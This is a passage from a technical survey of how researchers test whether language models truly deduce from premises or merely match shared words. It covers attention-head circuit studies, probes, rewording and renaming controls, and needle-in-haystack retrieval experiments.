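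Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, avoided that problem by comparing passages within the same solutions. They used GPT-5 to label parts of three models' written reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. Because each operation occurs with many different words, they could compare how much the words and the hidden states each contributed.

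| Model | Words of the passage | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.849 | 0.937 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.041 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.802 | 0.899 | 0.097 |

The scores are AUCs averaged over the eight operations, so random guessing would give 0.5. The words alone already gave very high scores, but the hidden states gave higher ones in all three models.

For each passage, Jeong and colleagues then chose one with similar words but a different operation, and another with different words but the same operation. If the probe mainly followed the words, its score for the original passage should be closer to its score for the passage with similar words. For all eight operations, the median result instead showed a closer score for the passage with the same operation. The confidence interval excluded zero for five operations, including deduction, but not for recall,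 algebra or arithmetic. The probes also performed well on passages containing words typical of a different operation, with average AUCs of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These are good controls for the words of a passage, but the text-only classifier read only the passage, while the hidden states also contained information from everything before it. Jeong and colleagues found that blocking attention to the preceding 30 tokens weakened the signal at the start of a passage. They interpret this as evidence that the operation depends on earlier reasoning, but it could also depend on earlier words. A fairer comparison would use a classifier that also read the preceding text.

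A stronger classifier than word counts would also help. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such classifiers to check probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests written to contain misleading words, the probes were 79% accurate. Text-only baselines that included word sequences and sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning) reached about 62%.

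A strong text-only classifier could plausibly close much of the gap on Jeong and colleagues' labels, because GPT-5 assigned them by reading the text. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sample passages. The hidden states may therefore show that a model represents what its written reasoning is doing at each point. Labels taken from the text can't show whether the model uses that representation to carry out the deduction.

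## Telling word lookup from deduction in circuit studies

Word matching can be part of deduction, though it has so far appeared here as a rival explanation. Formal systems find proofs by matching symbols. To prove "Erin is white" by backward chaining, a program looks for a rule that concludes "white", makes that rule's condition its next goal, and repeats this until it reaches a stated fact. None of these steps depends on what "white" means. If a head attends to P3 because P3 contains "white", it might be taking the first step of such a proof, in which case it would be wrong to dismiss it as a string matcher.

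This is a strong objection, so a head's reliance on matching isn't by itself evidence against deduction. The kind of matching matters. Studying circuits, the sets of components that together produce an answer, is a good way to identify the kind, because researchers can alter the prompt or a single component and see how the answer changes.

### When matching amounts to a proof

Role-blind matching accepts any premise that contains a given word. Role-aware matching also depends on where the word stands. In a backward search for "white", it accepts a rule that concludes "white" but not a rule that has "white" as its condition. Chained matching repeats the role-aware step and carries each result forward as the next goal. In the running example, it works like this:

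1. The goal is "Erin is white". No fact states this, and only P3 concludes "white". The new goal is "Erin is rough".
2. "Rough" occurs in both P2 and P3, but only P2 concludes it. The new goal is "Erin is cold".
3. "Cold" occurs in both P1 and P2. P1 states the goal, so the search ends.

The search selects exactly P3, P2 and P1. It never selects D4, because no goal concerns whether Erin is young. The program described earlier that looks for the shortest chain of shared words also finds these three premises, but the two procedures come apart when P3 is reversed to read "If someone is white then they are rough":

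| Procedure | Original prompt | P3 reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-blind matching, one round | P1, P3, D4 | P1, P3, D4 |
| Shortest chain of shared words | P1, P2, P3 | P1, P2, P3 |
| Role-aware matching, one step | P3 | Nothing |
| Role-aware matching, chained | P3, P2, P1 | Nothing |

The search also has to keep track of the name, because the rules only mention "someone". A search that ignored the name Erin would still succeed here, since nobody else is cold, and only a decoy such as "Dave is cold" would reveal the error.

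In larger prompts, a backward search may have to try several rules and keep track of several goals rather than follow a single chain. In the "Fiona is nice" prompt, for example, three rules contain "nice", and some rules have two conditions. A model that searches correctly may therefore attend to rules that turn out not to help. A test for deduction should require more than high average attention to the gold premises, but less than perfect agreement with them.

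### Small models that chain their matches

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found chained matching in a six-layer network with one attention head per layer. They trained it on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 nodes each. Each prompt lists the tree's edges and names the root and a goal at the end of one branch, and the network must write the path from root to goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

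Since a node can have two children, the network often has to work backwards from the goal to choose the first step. The first layer copies each edge's upper node to the position of its lower node, and copies the goal to the end of the prompt. Each later layer can then find the edge that leads down to the current node and copy its upper node, which moves the search up one level. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads". In the running example, this would correspond to finding the rule that concludes "white" and taking "rough" as the next goal.

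They tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 carries the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They swapped the heads' outputs between such trees, and the network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than showing that the network relies on the heads, because it also tests what their outputs represent.

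For longer paths, the network worked out several partial paths in parallel and merged them. It also used a rule of thumb that raised the probability of child nodes with children of their own. One network can therefore use both deduction and shortcuts, and the mix can depend on how hard the problem is.

In theory, a single transformer layer can do chained matching. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs one that traces the path from goal to root, provided that it writes out one step at a time and the nodes' vectors are linearly independent.

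Brinkmann and colleagues made the matching easier by giving each node two tokens, one for the upper end of an edge and one for the lower end. The network could read a node's role from the token itself, which is impossible with a word like "white". Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with one token per node and removed a bias in how the trees were generated. Their network still reached 99.9% accuracy, so it must have learned to tell the roles apart, presumably from each node's position in its pair.

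They examined role more closely in a second task. The prompt lists five implications between letters, such as A→B and B→C, and the task is to decide whether another implication follows. A two-layer network with one head per layer learned to write out the chain of rules and then the answer. After writing A→B, it has to continue with the rule that starts from B, although B also occurs at the end of A→B. Across 4,096 new problems, the head put an average of 99.8% of its attention on the right source when choosing the next rule.

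This head searches forwards, so it needs to find the letter in a rule's condition, not in its conclusion. Maltoni and Ferrara found signs of how it distinguishes these positions. When they decoded the hidden states, the letters that begin a rule also carried a trace of a comma, and the head searches from a comma. The match may therefore combine the letter with a marker of its position. Such a marker is easy to learn in this task because the rules always have the same layout, while English rules vary much more.

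Writing out the steps also helped a lot, because each intermediate result became part of the text. When the network had to answer immediately, even a six-layer version memorised its training examples and did little better than guessing on new ones.

### Finding the rule and choosing the fact

Models trained on ordinary text are harder to analyse. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied three of them, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, on short problems of this form:

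- Rules: K or L implies M. S implies T.
- Facts: K is true. L is false. S is true.
- Query: what is the truth value of M?

The model learns from worked examples in the prompt to begin its answer with the relevant fact, here "K is true". Hong and colleagues examined the model just before it writes the first letter, when it must already have found the rule and chosen the fact. They tested the two smaller models only on rules with "or".

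In Gemma-2-9B, they identified 13 important heads and divided them into four families:

- **Rule-locating heads** read from the queried letter, M. One of them puts more than 85% of its attention on the M in the conclusion of "K or L implies M".
- **Mover heads** copy the information gathered at the queried letter to the end of the prompt.
- **Fact-processing heads** read from the end of the prompt and attend to the facts. One puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence with the right fact.
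- **Decision heads** attend to the letter that should begin the answer, K. When the model answers correctly, one of them puts about 80% of its attention there.

The researchers tested what the rule-locating heads do with two main interventions. In the first, they changed the queried letter from M to T, so the correct answer began with S instead of K. They then copied parts of each head's computation from the altered run into the original one. Copying the vector that a rule-locating head searches with pushed the answer towards S. For a mover head, only copying the content it passes on had an effect, which suggests that it attends to the same place whatever the query.

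In the second, they swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Copying the keys for the rules from the altered prompt into the original one weakened the right answer most when done in the rule-locating heads. These heads evidently respond to something in the text and don't just attend to a fixed position.

The researchers also tested whether the four families are sufficient by running the original prompt with all other heads frozen at their outputs for a query about the other rule. A score of 1 means the model favours the right letter as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours the other rule's letter just as strongly.

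| Heads allowed to respond to the original query | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Without the rule-locating heads, both models answer as if the query were about the other rule. But the test behind the 0.94 covers only the processing from the queried letter onward. The two prompts are identical up to that letter, and these models only attend backwards, so freezing a head doesn't change anything earlier. The four families are enough to carry the effect of changing the query, but other heads may have done essential work on the rules and facts before that letter. Hong and colleagues describe verifying that a reasoning circuit is sufficient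 as a major open problem.

None of these results shows that the rule-locating heads respond to M's role, because the first step could be pure word lookup. Within the problem, M occurs only once before the question, in the conclusion of a rule. A head that attends to the earlier occurrence of the queried word would therefore always find the right conclusion. It would also attend to T when the query changes to T, and to M's new position when the rules change places.

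The six worked examples in each Mistral prompt might contain some evidence about role. If each example uses five letters drawn at random from the alphabet, the queried letter also occurs in at least one example in about 72% of prompts, sometimes in a condition and sometimes in a conclusion. The published percentages for Mistral exclude attention to these examples. Comparing attention to the letter in conditions with attention to it in conclusions would be an easy first test.

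Choosing the fact is different because no single match is enough. The rule's letters match both "K is true" and "L is false", and the word "true" matches the facts about both K and S. Only K's fact matches both the letters and the word. This step was also harder for Mistral, which answered 96% of queries about the simple rule correctly but only 70% of those about the rule with "or". Its errors on the "or" rule always began with the wrong letter.

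Gemma-2-27B, which also had to handle "and", provides the best evidence of sensitivity to logic. If K is true and L is false, changing "or" to "and" leaves every letter in place, but the answer should now begin with L because the rule can't apply when L is false. Two heads that attend to "and" and "or" strongly influenced how the answer changed, and a match between the query and the premises can't explain that.

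### Looking up facts under eleven rules

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers more logic, with prompts that use eleven rules, including De Morgan's laws. A typical prompt gives the truth values of two letters, defines a third letter as "not the first or not the second", and asks for its value. Some prompts require two steps. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Mistral and two Qwen3 models.

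One experiment replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. Averaging did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the logical expression, and late layers for the query. This sequence was the same when the facts came after the expression, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

Chen and colleagues also copied hidden states between prompts with different answers to trace how the models retrieve facts. In the middle layers, some of the effect of copying moved from the words "True" and "False" to tokens that refer to variables, which they interpret as the model looking up each letter's value. This shift was clearest in Qwen3 and negligible in Mistral. The models also kept relying on the fact tokens in late layers, more so for rules that were harder for them.

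Of the 20,000 prompt pairs, 19,808 differ only in the facts' truth values. This design is good for tracing how a value reaches the answer, because both prompts contain the same letters and word overlap can't cause the difference. But it can't show how the model finds the fact. The model might find "B is False" by matching the letter B, then process the value in a way that is consistent with the logic. The model also has little to select, since every fact in the published templates gives the value of a letter that the expression uses.

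Disabling heads confirmed that fact retrieval matters in some of the models. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, disabling eight fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.24. Disabling eight heads outside the identified groups had almost no effect. The effect was less specific to fact-retrieval heads in Llama, where disabling any of the groups did similar damage, and in Mistral, where disabling random heads also hurt accuracy.

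### A score for whether a statement is true

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, give a model premises, a statement, and the possible answers "true" and "false". For each head, they take the dot product of the key vector at the end of the statement with the query vector at each answer, using no vectors from the premises' positions. They treat the answer with the higher score as the head's prediction.

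The word "true" doesn't repeat anything in the statement, so word overlap can't raise the score directly. But the hidden state at the end of the statement may contain information that matching heads put there. The score also doesn't identify any premises, so even a correct verdict wouldn't show how the model reached it.

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best heads on PrOntoQA-OOD, where these heads often did better than the model's own answers. Their success carried over unevenly to two other datasets, PARARULE Plus and an extended version of Multi-LogiEval. One head in a small Qwen2.5 model scored between 71% and 80% on PARARULE Plus, compared with 62% to 65% for the model itself. On one-step questions from Multi-LogiEval, where half the answers are "yes" and half are "no", the same head scored only 24%. A score so far below chance suggests that the head still detects something, but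 that its signal favors the wrong answer on these questions. The researchers warn that careless calibration can select heads that exploit a question's phrasing.

They also disabled the ten best heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On one-step problems with one distractor, accuracy fell from 86% to 73%, compared with 84% after disabling ten random heads. But with five distractors, disabling the best heads raised accuracy from 61% to 65%. This increase would be surprising if the heads were essential for separating relevant premises from irrelevant ones.

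### What disabling and patching can settle

Disabling a head shows whether the model needs it for a task, and patching shows whether the head carries some of the difference between two prompts. If the prompts differ in both their logic and the words shared by the question and premises, patching can't show which difference the head responds to.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) ran into this problem in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. Their models write each step of a proof in a compact notation that states which known letters they use and which rule they apply. To find the heads that select rules, the researchers replaced a rule's condition with a new letter. This stops the rule from applying, but it also stops the condition from matching any known letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the original activations of one head raised the probability of the right rule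 by more than 30 percentage points. That head clearly matters for choosing the rule, but it could be only matching letters.

The same is true of their ablations. Disabling about 3% of each model's heads, chosen by this kind of analysis, reduced the accuracy of individual proof steps almost to zero, far below the level with random heads disabled. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than disabling random heads did. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses its deductive heads for general knowledge too. It could equally mean that some of the heads do something more basic that many tasks require, such as finding repeated text.

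Word matching is less able to explain one of their contrasts. They changed the worked examples to demonstrate a depth-first search instead of a breadth-first one, and kept the problem the same. This can change which letter the model should reason from next without changing the matches within the problem. The heads that produce this effect must respond to something other than those matches, such as the order of search.

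The main contrasts in these studies differ in how well they separate words from logic:

| Change to the prompt | Matching words | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about another letter (Hong and colleagues) | Change | Changes |
| Swap the order of two rules (Hong and colleagues) | Same, in new positions | Same |
| Replace a rule's condition with a new letter (Nguyen and colleagues) | Change | Changes |
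| Change the facts' truth values (Hong and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | Same | Changes |
| Change "or" to "and" (Hong and colleagues) | Same | Changes |
| Reverse a rule (not among these tests) | Same | Changes |

Changing the truth values or the connective "or" separates the effect of wording from that of logic, but only for the steps after the model has found the rule. A test of how the model finds the rule needs prompts in which the queried word appears in the wrong role.

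### A rule with the queried word in its condition

A researcher can easily set up the missing test in the running example by adding the distractor "If someone is white then they are green" (D6). D6 repeats "white" but can't help prove that Erin is white, so the answer and the gold premises stay the same.

The toy head from earlier, which gives every matching premise a score of 3, would now put 43% of its attention at "white" on P3 and 43% on D6. A role-aware head that gives a correct match the same score would put 72% on P3 and 4% on D6. Real heads will fall between the two, but the predictions are far enough apart that a modest number of prompts should distinguish them.

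The wording needs some care. D6 contains "is white", just like the query, while P3 contains "are white". Many heads respond more strongly to longer repeats, so they might favour D6 for that reason alone. The word also comes last in P3 but not in D6. Writing each rule in two ways solves both problems:

| Role of "white" | Early in the sentence | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Someone is white if they are rough. | If someone is rough then they are white. |
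| Condition | If someone is white then they are green. | Someone is green if they are white. |

Within each column, the rules repeat the same query words and have "white" in a similar position. In a backward search, a role-aware head should attend more to the conclusion in both columns. A head that does so only in the second column may simply attend more to words after "then".

The rules should also come before the facts, so that the model can't yet have derived anything about Erin when it reads the rules. If the facts came first, a model that reasons forwards could derive "Erin is white" while reading the prompt and then apply D6 to conclude that Erin is green. The hidden states at D6 might then contain the conclusion that the query asks about, and attending to them would be sensible.

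Hong and colleagues' prompts already have this order, so they would be easy to adapt. Changing the second rule from "S implies T" to "M implies T" makes the queried letter the conclusion of one rule and the condition of another. Some of the worked examples should contain the same pattern, so that the model has seen it before it reaches the question.

If a rule-locating head attended equally to the two rules, it would only be doing word lookup. The model as a whole might still deduce the answer, because later heads could discard the wrong rule. To check this, a researcher could patch between a prompt with P3 and one with P3 reversed, and look for the first layer where the difference affects the answer. If accuracy also dropped sharply when D6 was added, later heads probably weren't discarding it.

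If the head clearly preferred the conclusion, it would pass the test for one role-aware step. To show that the model chains such steps, a researcher would still have to show that it carries "rough" forward as the next goal. Causal scrubbing could test this, as it did in the tree network. The researcher would take two prompts that lead to the same intermediate goal from different queries, such as "Erin is white" and "Erin is tall", and swap the activations thought to carry "Erin is rough". If the model still completed both proofs, but used a different rule when given activations that carried a different goal, this would be strong evidence that it uses the intermediate goal.

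## Rewording the question or the premises

The distractor D6 repeats the word "white" but gives it the wrong role. A rewording control instead rephrases the query or the premises so that they share fewer words, without changing the answer.

### Removing one link at a time

1. List the content words that link the query to the gold premises, and the gold premises to one another.
2. Choose one link and rephrase the sentence on one side of it.
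3. Confirm that the answer still follows.
4. Measure how much word overlap and similarity in meaning remain.
5. Run the same head or probe analysis on the new prompts, without refitting anything.

In the running example, the query shares "Erin" with P1 and "white" with P3, P1 shares "cold" with P2, and P2 shares "rough" with P3. Rewording the query as "Is Erin the colour of fresh snow?" removes only the "white" link. Rewording P3 in the same way would link it to the query again, through "colour", "fresh" and "snow".

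The link to P1 can easily mislead a researcher. At the end of the original query, the toy head gives P1, P3 and D4 31% of its attention each. After the rewording it matches only "Erin", so P3 drops to 2%, while P1 and D4 rise to 44% each. The average gold premise still gets 16% and the average distractor 10%, so someone who compared only the averages would wrongly think that the head can find gold premises without shared words. The attention on P3 is a better check because the rewording removed P3's match with the question.

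The name "Erin" has no synonym, so when the question and the premises share it, removing the overlap requires alias renaming. This method uses a new name in the question and adds a premise that connects it to the old one. Invented words like "yumpus" can't be reworded either.

The links inside the chain need to be reworded separately, and each statement must still imply the condition it is supposed to satisfy. Changing P1 to "Erin is freezing" keeps the proof valid, since anyone who is freezing is cold. But if P2 becomes "If someone is freezing then they are rough", the proof fails, because Erin could be cold without freezing. For the "rough" link, P3 could become "If someone is uneven to the touch then they are white".

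A program can't check these steps, because the formal theory behind the prompt contains no rule about fresh snow. People who haven't seen the original should answer the reworded items, including some whose correct answer is "false". They will probably find ambiguities that were hard to notice in the templates, such as "rough", which can mean "rude" when it describes a person.

Which side to reword also depends on whether the analysis examines attention or hidden states. If the premises come first, a model that only attends backwards computes the same hidden states for them whatever the question is. Rewording the question then changes only the query vectors that attention heads match against the premises, which makes it a clean test of attention. But it can't test a probe that reads the premises' hidden states, because the probe's input and score stay the same. Testing such a probe requires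 rewording the premises, or rewording the question in prompts that put it first. A researcher who rewords the gold premises should reword some distractors too.

### What the rewording leaves behind

Running the overlap baseline again shows how much a matcher can still find. These are its F1 scores on three versions of the running example:

| Version | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
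| Original | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Query reworded | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Query, P1 and P3 reworded | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When only the query is reworded, the matcher still reaches P3 in the third round, through "cold" and "rough". When all three sentences are reworded, it never gets past P1, because no chain of shared words leads through the proof.

Similarity in meaning needs its own baseline, such as using an embedding model to rank the premises by similarity to the query. This would probably expose a flaw in "the colour of fresh snow". Snow suggests cold, and both P1 and P2 contain "cold", so the new query may have removed one link to the gold premises and added two weaker ones. "The colour of chalk" would be better.

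In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) show how much such a ranking can find without shared words. They hid sentences like "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" in up to a million characters of book text. Some questions were one step away from the hidden sentence, such as which character can't eat fish-based meals, and others were two steps away, such as who can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In the longest texts, the embedding model's top 96 of 5,730 lines covered the hidden sentences for the one-step questions, but the two-step questions required about a fifth of the text. Similarity in meaning is therefore a strong cue when the rewording is close but a weak one when it takes an extra inference.

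*UNREAL* (2026) describes a way to measure similarity with the model's own vectors. For each attention head, the method averages the query vectors over the question and the key vectors over each chunk of text, then takes the dot product of the two averages. The results are averaged over the heads in a layer. This score is closer to what attention heads compute than a score from a separate embedding model, which also makes it a less independent baseline.

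### Reading the result

| Signal on the premise | Accuracy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Holds | The head or probe doesn't need the removed word. |
| Falls | Holds | The signal was tracking the word, and the model can answer without it. |
| Falls | Falls | The rewording may have broken comprehension, so the test is inconclusive. |
| Persists | Falls | The model may find the premise but fail to use it with the new wording. |

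If the signal persists after rewording removes the shared word, string matching on that word can't explain it. The model could still be matching by meaning, which concept induction heads might support. Reversing P3 in the reworded prompt would test for that.

A signal that falls while accuracy holds is the clearest evidence of string matching, provided that the unusual wording didn't cause the drop. A second rewording that keeps the shared word can test this. "Would you say that Erin is white?" has as many words as "Is Erin the colour of fresh snow?", but it still contains "white". If attention to P3 falls equally with both rewordings, the loss of "white" can't be the reason. If it falls only when "white" is removed, the result still applies only to the head or probe under study. Another head may have selected P3 by its meaning, which would explain why the model still answers correctly.

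When both fall, a researcher can check whether the model understands the new phrase by asking it whether something white is the colour of chalk. It also helps to report the signal separately for items the model answers correctly in both versions, although some correct answers to true-or-false queries will be lucky guesses.

Testing the original probe unchanged on the reworded prompts shows what its published score depended on. Refitting it on those prompts shows whether the model's internal states still contain information about the gold premises in any form the probe can learn. If the original probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the model may well represent something useful, but the original score still depended on the old wording. The refitted probe may also have learned a new shortcut, so it needs to beat both the overlap baseline and the embedding baseline on the reworded prompts.

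### Finding a fact without shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a common test of long-context models, which hides one relevant sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack). In NoLiMa, about 7% of the question's words recur in the needle, compared with about 90% in the standard version. Each needle states a fact about a named character, and the question describes the character in terms that only world knowledge connects to that fact. The sentence about Stuart the vegan comes from this benchmark.

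Only the link between the question and the needle is non-literal. The needle contains the answer, "Stuart", so the model can copy the name once it has found the right sentence. Modarressi and colleagues also removed text from the haystack that resembled the question's key words. This removes accidental distractors, but it also makes the needle easier to find by meaning.

GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models dropped below half of their short-text scores. Scores fell much less with length when the question repeated the needle's words, but they were lower when the haystack contained a distracting sentence with a key word from the question. *UNREAL* similarly found that passages chosen by a retrieval system lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages.

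Newer models do much better. Banerjee and colleagues tested models on an adapted version with 16 cases at each length. At a million characters (over 200,000 tokens), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 16 one-step questions correctly. On the two-step questions, GPT-5 got 15 right and Gemini 3 Flash got 13. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got 8 one-step and 4 two-step questions right.

Small open models, which are the easiest to examine internally, still struggle when the question shares few words with the relevant text. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering test, the same model scored 85.2% and 75.4% at those lengths. The two tests differ in more than word overlap, but the gap suggests that rewording can easily lower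 a small model's accuracy along with the signal. Most deduction prompts are much shorter than 4,000 tokens, which should help.

This paper's method, which modulates the position signal according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer many questions that it had been getting wrong. So when accuracy falls after rewording, the model may have understood the new words but failed to find the sentence they refer to.

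A model's written reasoning can restore the word overlap that rewording removed. If the model writes "brandade contains fish, so a vegan can't eat it", its own text now contains the needle's word "vegan", and a head that matches strings can find the needle. This may explain why, in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, asking models to reason briefly before they answered and cited their evidence raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points on two-step questions, but only 2.2 points on one-step questions. In a rewording control for deduction, researchers should therefore record attention before the model writes anything, or count the words of its reasoning as part of the query.

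### Heads that write the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used NoLiMa to look for the attention heads behind this ability. Earlier methods gave a head credit when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model wrote next. The best head met this criterion 97% of the time on ordinary needle tests but 3% of the time on NoLiMa, even though Gema and colleagues kept only trials in which the model's answer was largely right. The signal fell while accuracy held, but the comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different items.

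Their own method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes. For each earlier token j, it calculates

c(j) = a(j) · (u · Wv(j))

Here a(j) is the head's attention to token j, Wv(j) is what the head would add to the hidden state if it attended only to that token, and u is the output vector of the correct answer token. The contribution c(j) is large when the head attends to token j and what it copies makes the answer more likely. In one of their illustrations, a head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours the answer "Yuki", so it contributes about 0. Another head puts only 8% there but contributes 1.3.

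The head's score compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n of the N tokens, the score is

(sum of c(j) inside the needle) − n / (N − n) · (sum of c(j) outside it)

averaged over the answer tokens that the model gets right. The factor n / (N − n) scales the outside sum down to the length of the needle. Gema and colleagues give an illustrative case with a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The needle contributes 4.7 and the rest of the text 58.3, which scales down to 0.23, so the score is about 4.5.

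They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing the vector that each head searches with by its average. A head treated this way can no longer direct its attention according to the question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials, measured by how well the output matched the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Heads disabled | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
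| Top 50 by literal copying on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by literal copying on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random heads (up to 50) | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the five other models, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

Disabling heads chosen for promoting the answer could make answers worse even if those heads retrieve nothing, so Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which promote the answer mainly from outside the needle. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. Disabling the top heads also left recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic close to normal, so it didn't impair the model in general.

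Disabling these heads also reduced literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less steeply, so many of them serve both kinds of retrieval. A simpler method that scored heads by attention weights in place of c(j) worked about as well in two models. It worked better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen this way left the model with a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Overall, a head's output is a more reliable guide than its attention weights, but not in every model.

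The list of heads also depends on the method. When Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time from a run with the needle into a run without it, the ten most important heads included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They treat the top LOCOS heads as collectively important, which is what the ablations tested.

The heads also mattered for tasks that come closer to reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 of them cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which includes questions about where an object is after a series of moves. But on MuSiQue, disabling the literal-copying heads reduced accuracy more than disabling these heads did in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

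None of this is evidence of deduction from premises, because NoLiMa only requires a model to find one sentence through a link it learned in training, and the prompt contains no rules to apply. LOCOS also identifies the heads that write the answer, which may not be the ones that recognised the needle. An earlier head could have connected "brandade" with "vegan" and passed the needle's location to the heads that write the answer.

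LOCOS would need changes before it could be used on ProofWriter. The answer there is "true" or "false", and a head that reads P2 to derive the intermediate conclusion "Erin is rough" wouldn't necessarily promote either word directly. LOCOS would then give that head a low score even if the proof depended on the head. A researcher could instead measure how much each head promotes "rough".

### Reworded deduction problems

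In 2020, Clark and colleagues introduced ParaRules, a reworded version of the deduction task. They asked crowdworkers to rephrase template sentences creatively, then assembled the results into 40,000 questions about some 2,000 theories. They noted that this tests robustness to paraphrase, not to natural language in general.

The ParaRules paraphrases vary the phrasing but tend to keep the words that matter for matching. Tafjord and colleagues quote "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold" for "Bob is cold", and "A kind person will certainly be young" for the rule that kind people are young. An attention head that matches "Bob", "cold", "kind" or "young" would find these sentences as easily as the originals. ParaRules therefore controls for wording only in items where a linking word has disappeared, and researchers have to measure the overlap to find those items.

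ParaRules also changes what counts as a premise. Crowdworkers rephrased all the facts about one person together, as in "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". In the running example, this would merge P1 and D4 into one sentence about Erin, which is gold because the proof needs one of its two facts. One round of matching on "Erin is white" would then select that sentence and P3, raising its F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. Rewording can thus make string matching more successful by removing a distractor that shares the query's name.

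PARARULE Plus is a larger dataset that rewords rules automatically with templates. According to *AbductionRules* (2022), each entity's attributes come from a single group of related words, such as "big", "strong" and "huge". The facts about an entity therefore share its name and resemble one another in meaning, so tests on this dataset also need an embedding baseline.

The original results on ParaRules are now mainly of historical interest. Tafjord and colleagues trained ProofWriter and PRover on a mixture of template sentences and paraphrases, then tested them on new paraphrases. Both performed well on the more varied language, and ProofWriter's proofs were correct about 3% more often. Because the systems had trained on paraphrases, this is closer to testing a refitted probe than an unchanged one. The tests also graded only answers and proofs, so they don't show how the systems found the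 premises.

None of the head and probe studies of deduction described so far repeated its internal analysis on reworded versions of the same problems. Tulchinskii and colleagues came closest by selecting heads on PrOntoQA-OOD and testing them on PARARULE Plus. But the two datasets differ in rules and vocabulary as well as wording, and the study's score doesn't identify premises. A direct test would pair each ParaRules item with a template version of the same theory, keep the pairs in which the rewording removed a shared-word link, and compare a head's attention to the same premise in both versions.

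## Renaming entities and adding decoys

The link between the query and P1 is a name, so rewording can't remove it. Researchers can instead change the name, usually by replacing it everywhere in the prompt. If Erin becomes Max throughout, the query is "Max is white", P1 is "Max is cold" and D4 is "Max is young". The query still shares one word with each of P1, P3 and D4, and none with the other premises. The toy head still gives each of those three 31% of its attention, and one round of matching still has an F1 of 0.67, so a pure string matcher would pass this test perfectly.

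### What consistent renaming does test

Consistent renaming shows whether a model depends on names it remembers from training. In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) replaced all the names in a set of ProofWriter theories with names absent from the training data. They made five such versions of each theory, and did the same with attributes. The version of the ProofWriter model that derives one conclusion at a time answered 99.8% of the original queries correctly, 97.8% with new attributes and 89.6% with new names.

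Some of the model's errors were strange. Given that blue people are quiet and that Chris and Steve are blue, it concluded that Dave is quiet, although the prompt doesn't mention Dave. It cited the rule and "Chris is blue" as proof, so it had picked two premises that belong together and then written the wrong name.

Word matching is enough to answer queries that merely repeat a premise, and accuracy on these stayed at 99.9% with the new names. Accuracy fell to 79.1% on queries that need one rule and 72.7% on those that need three.

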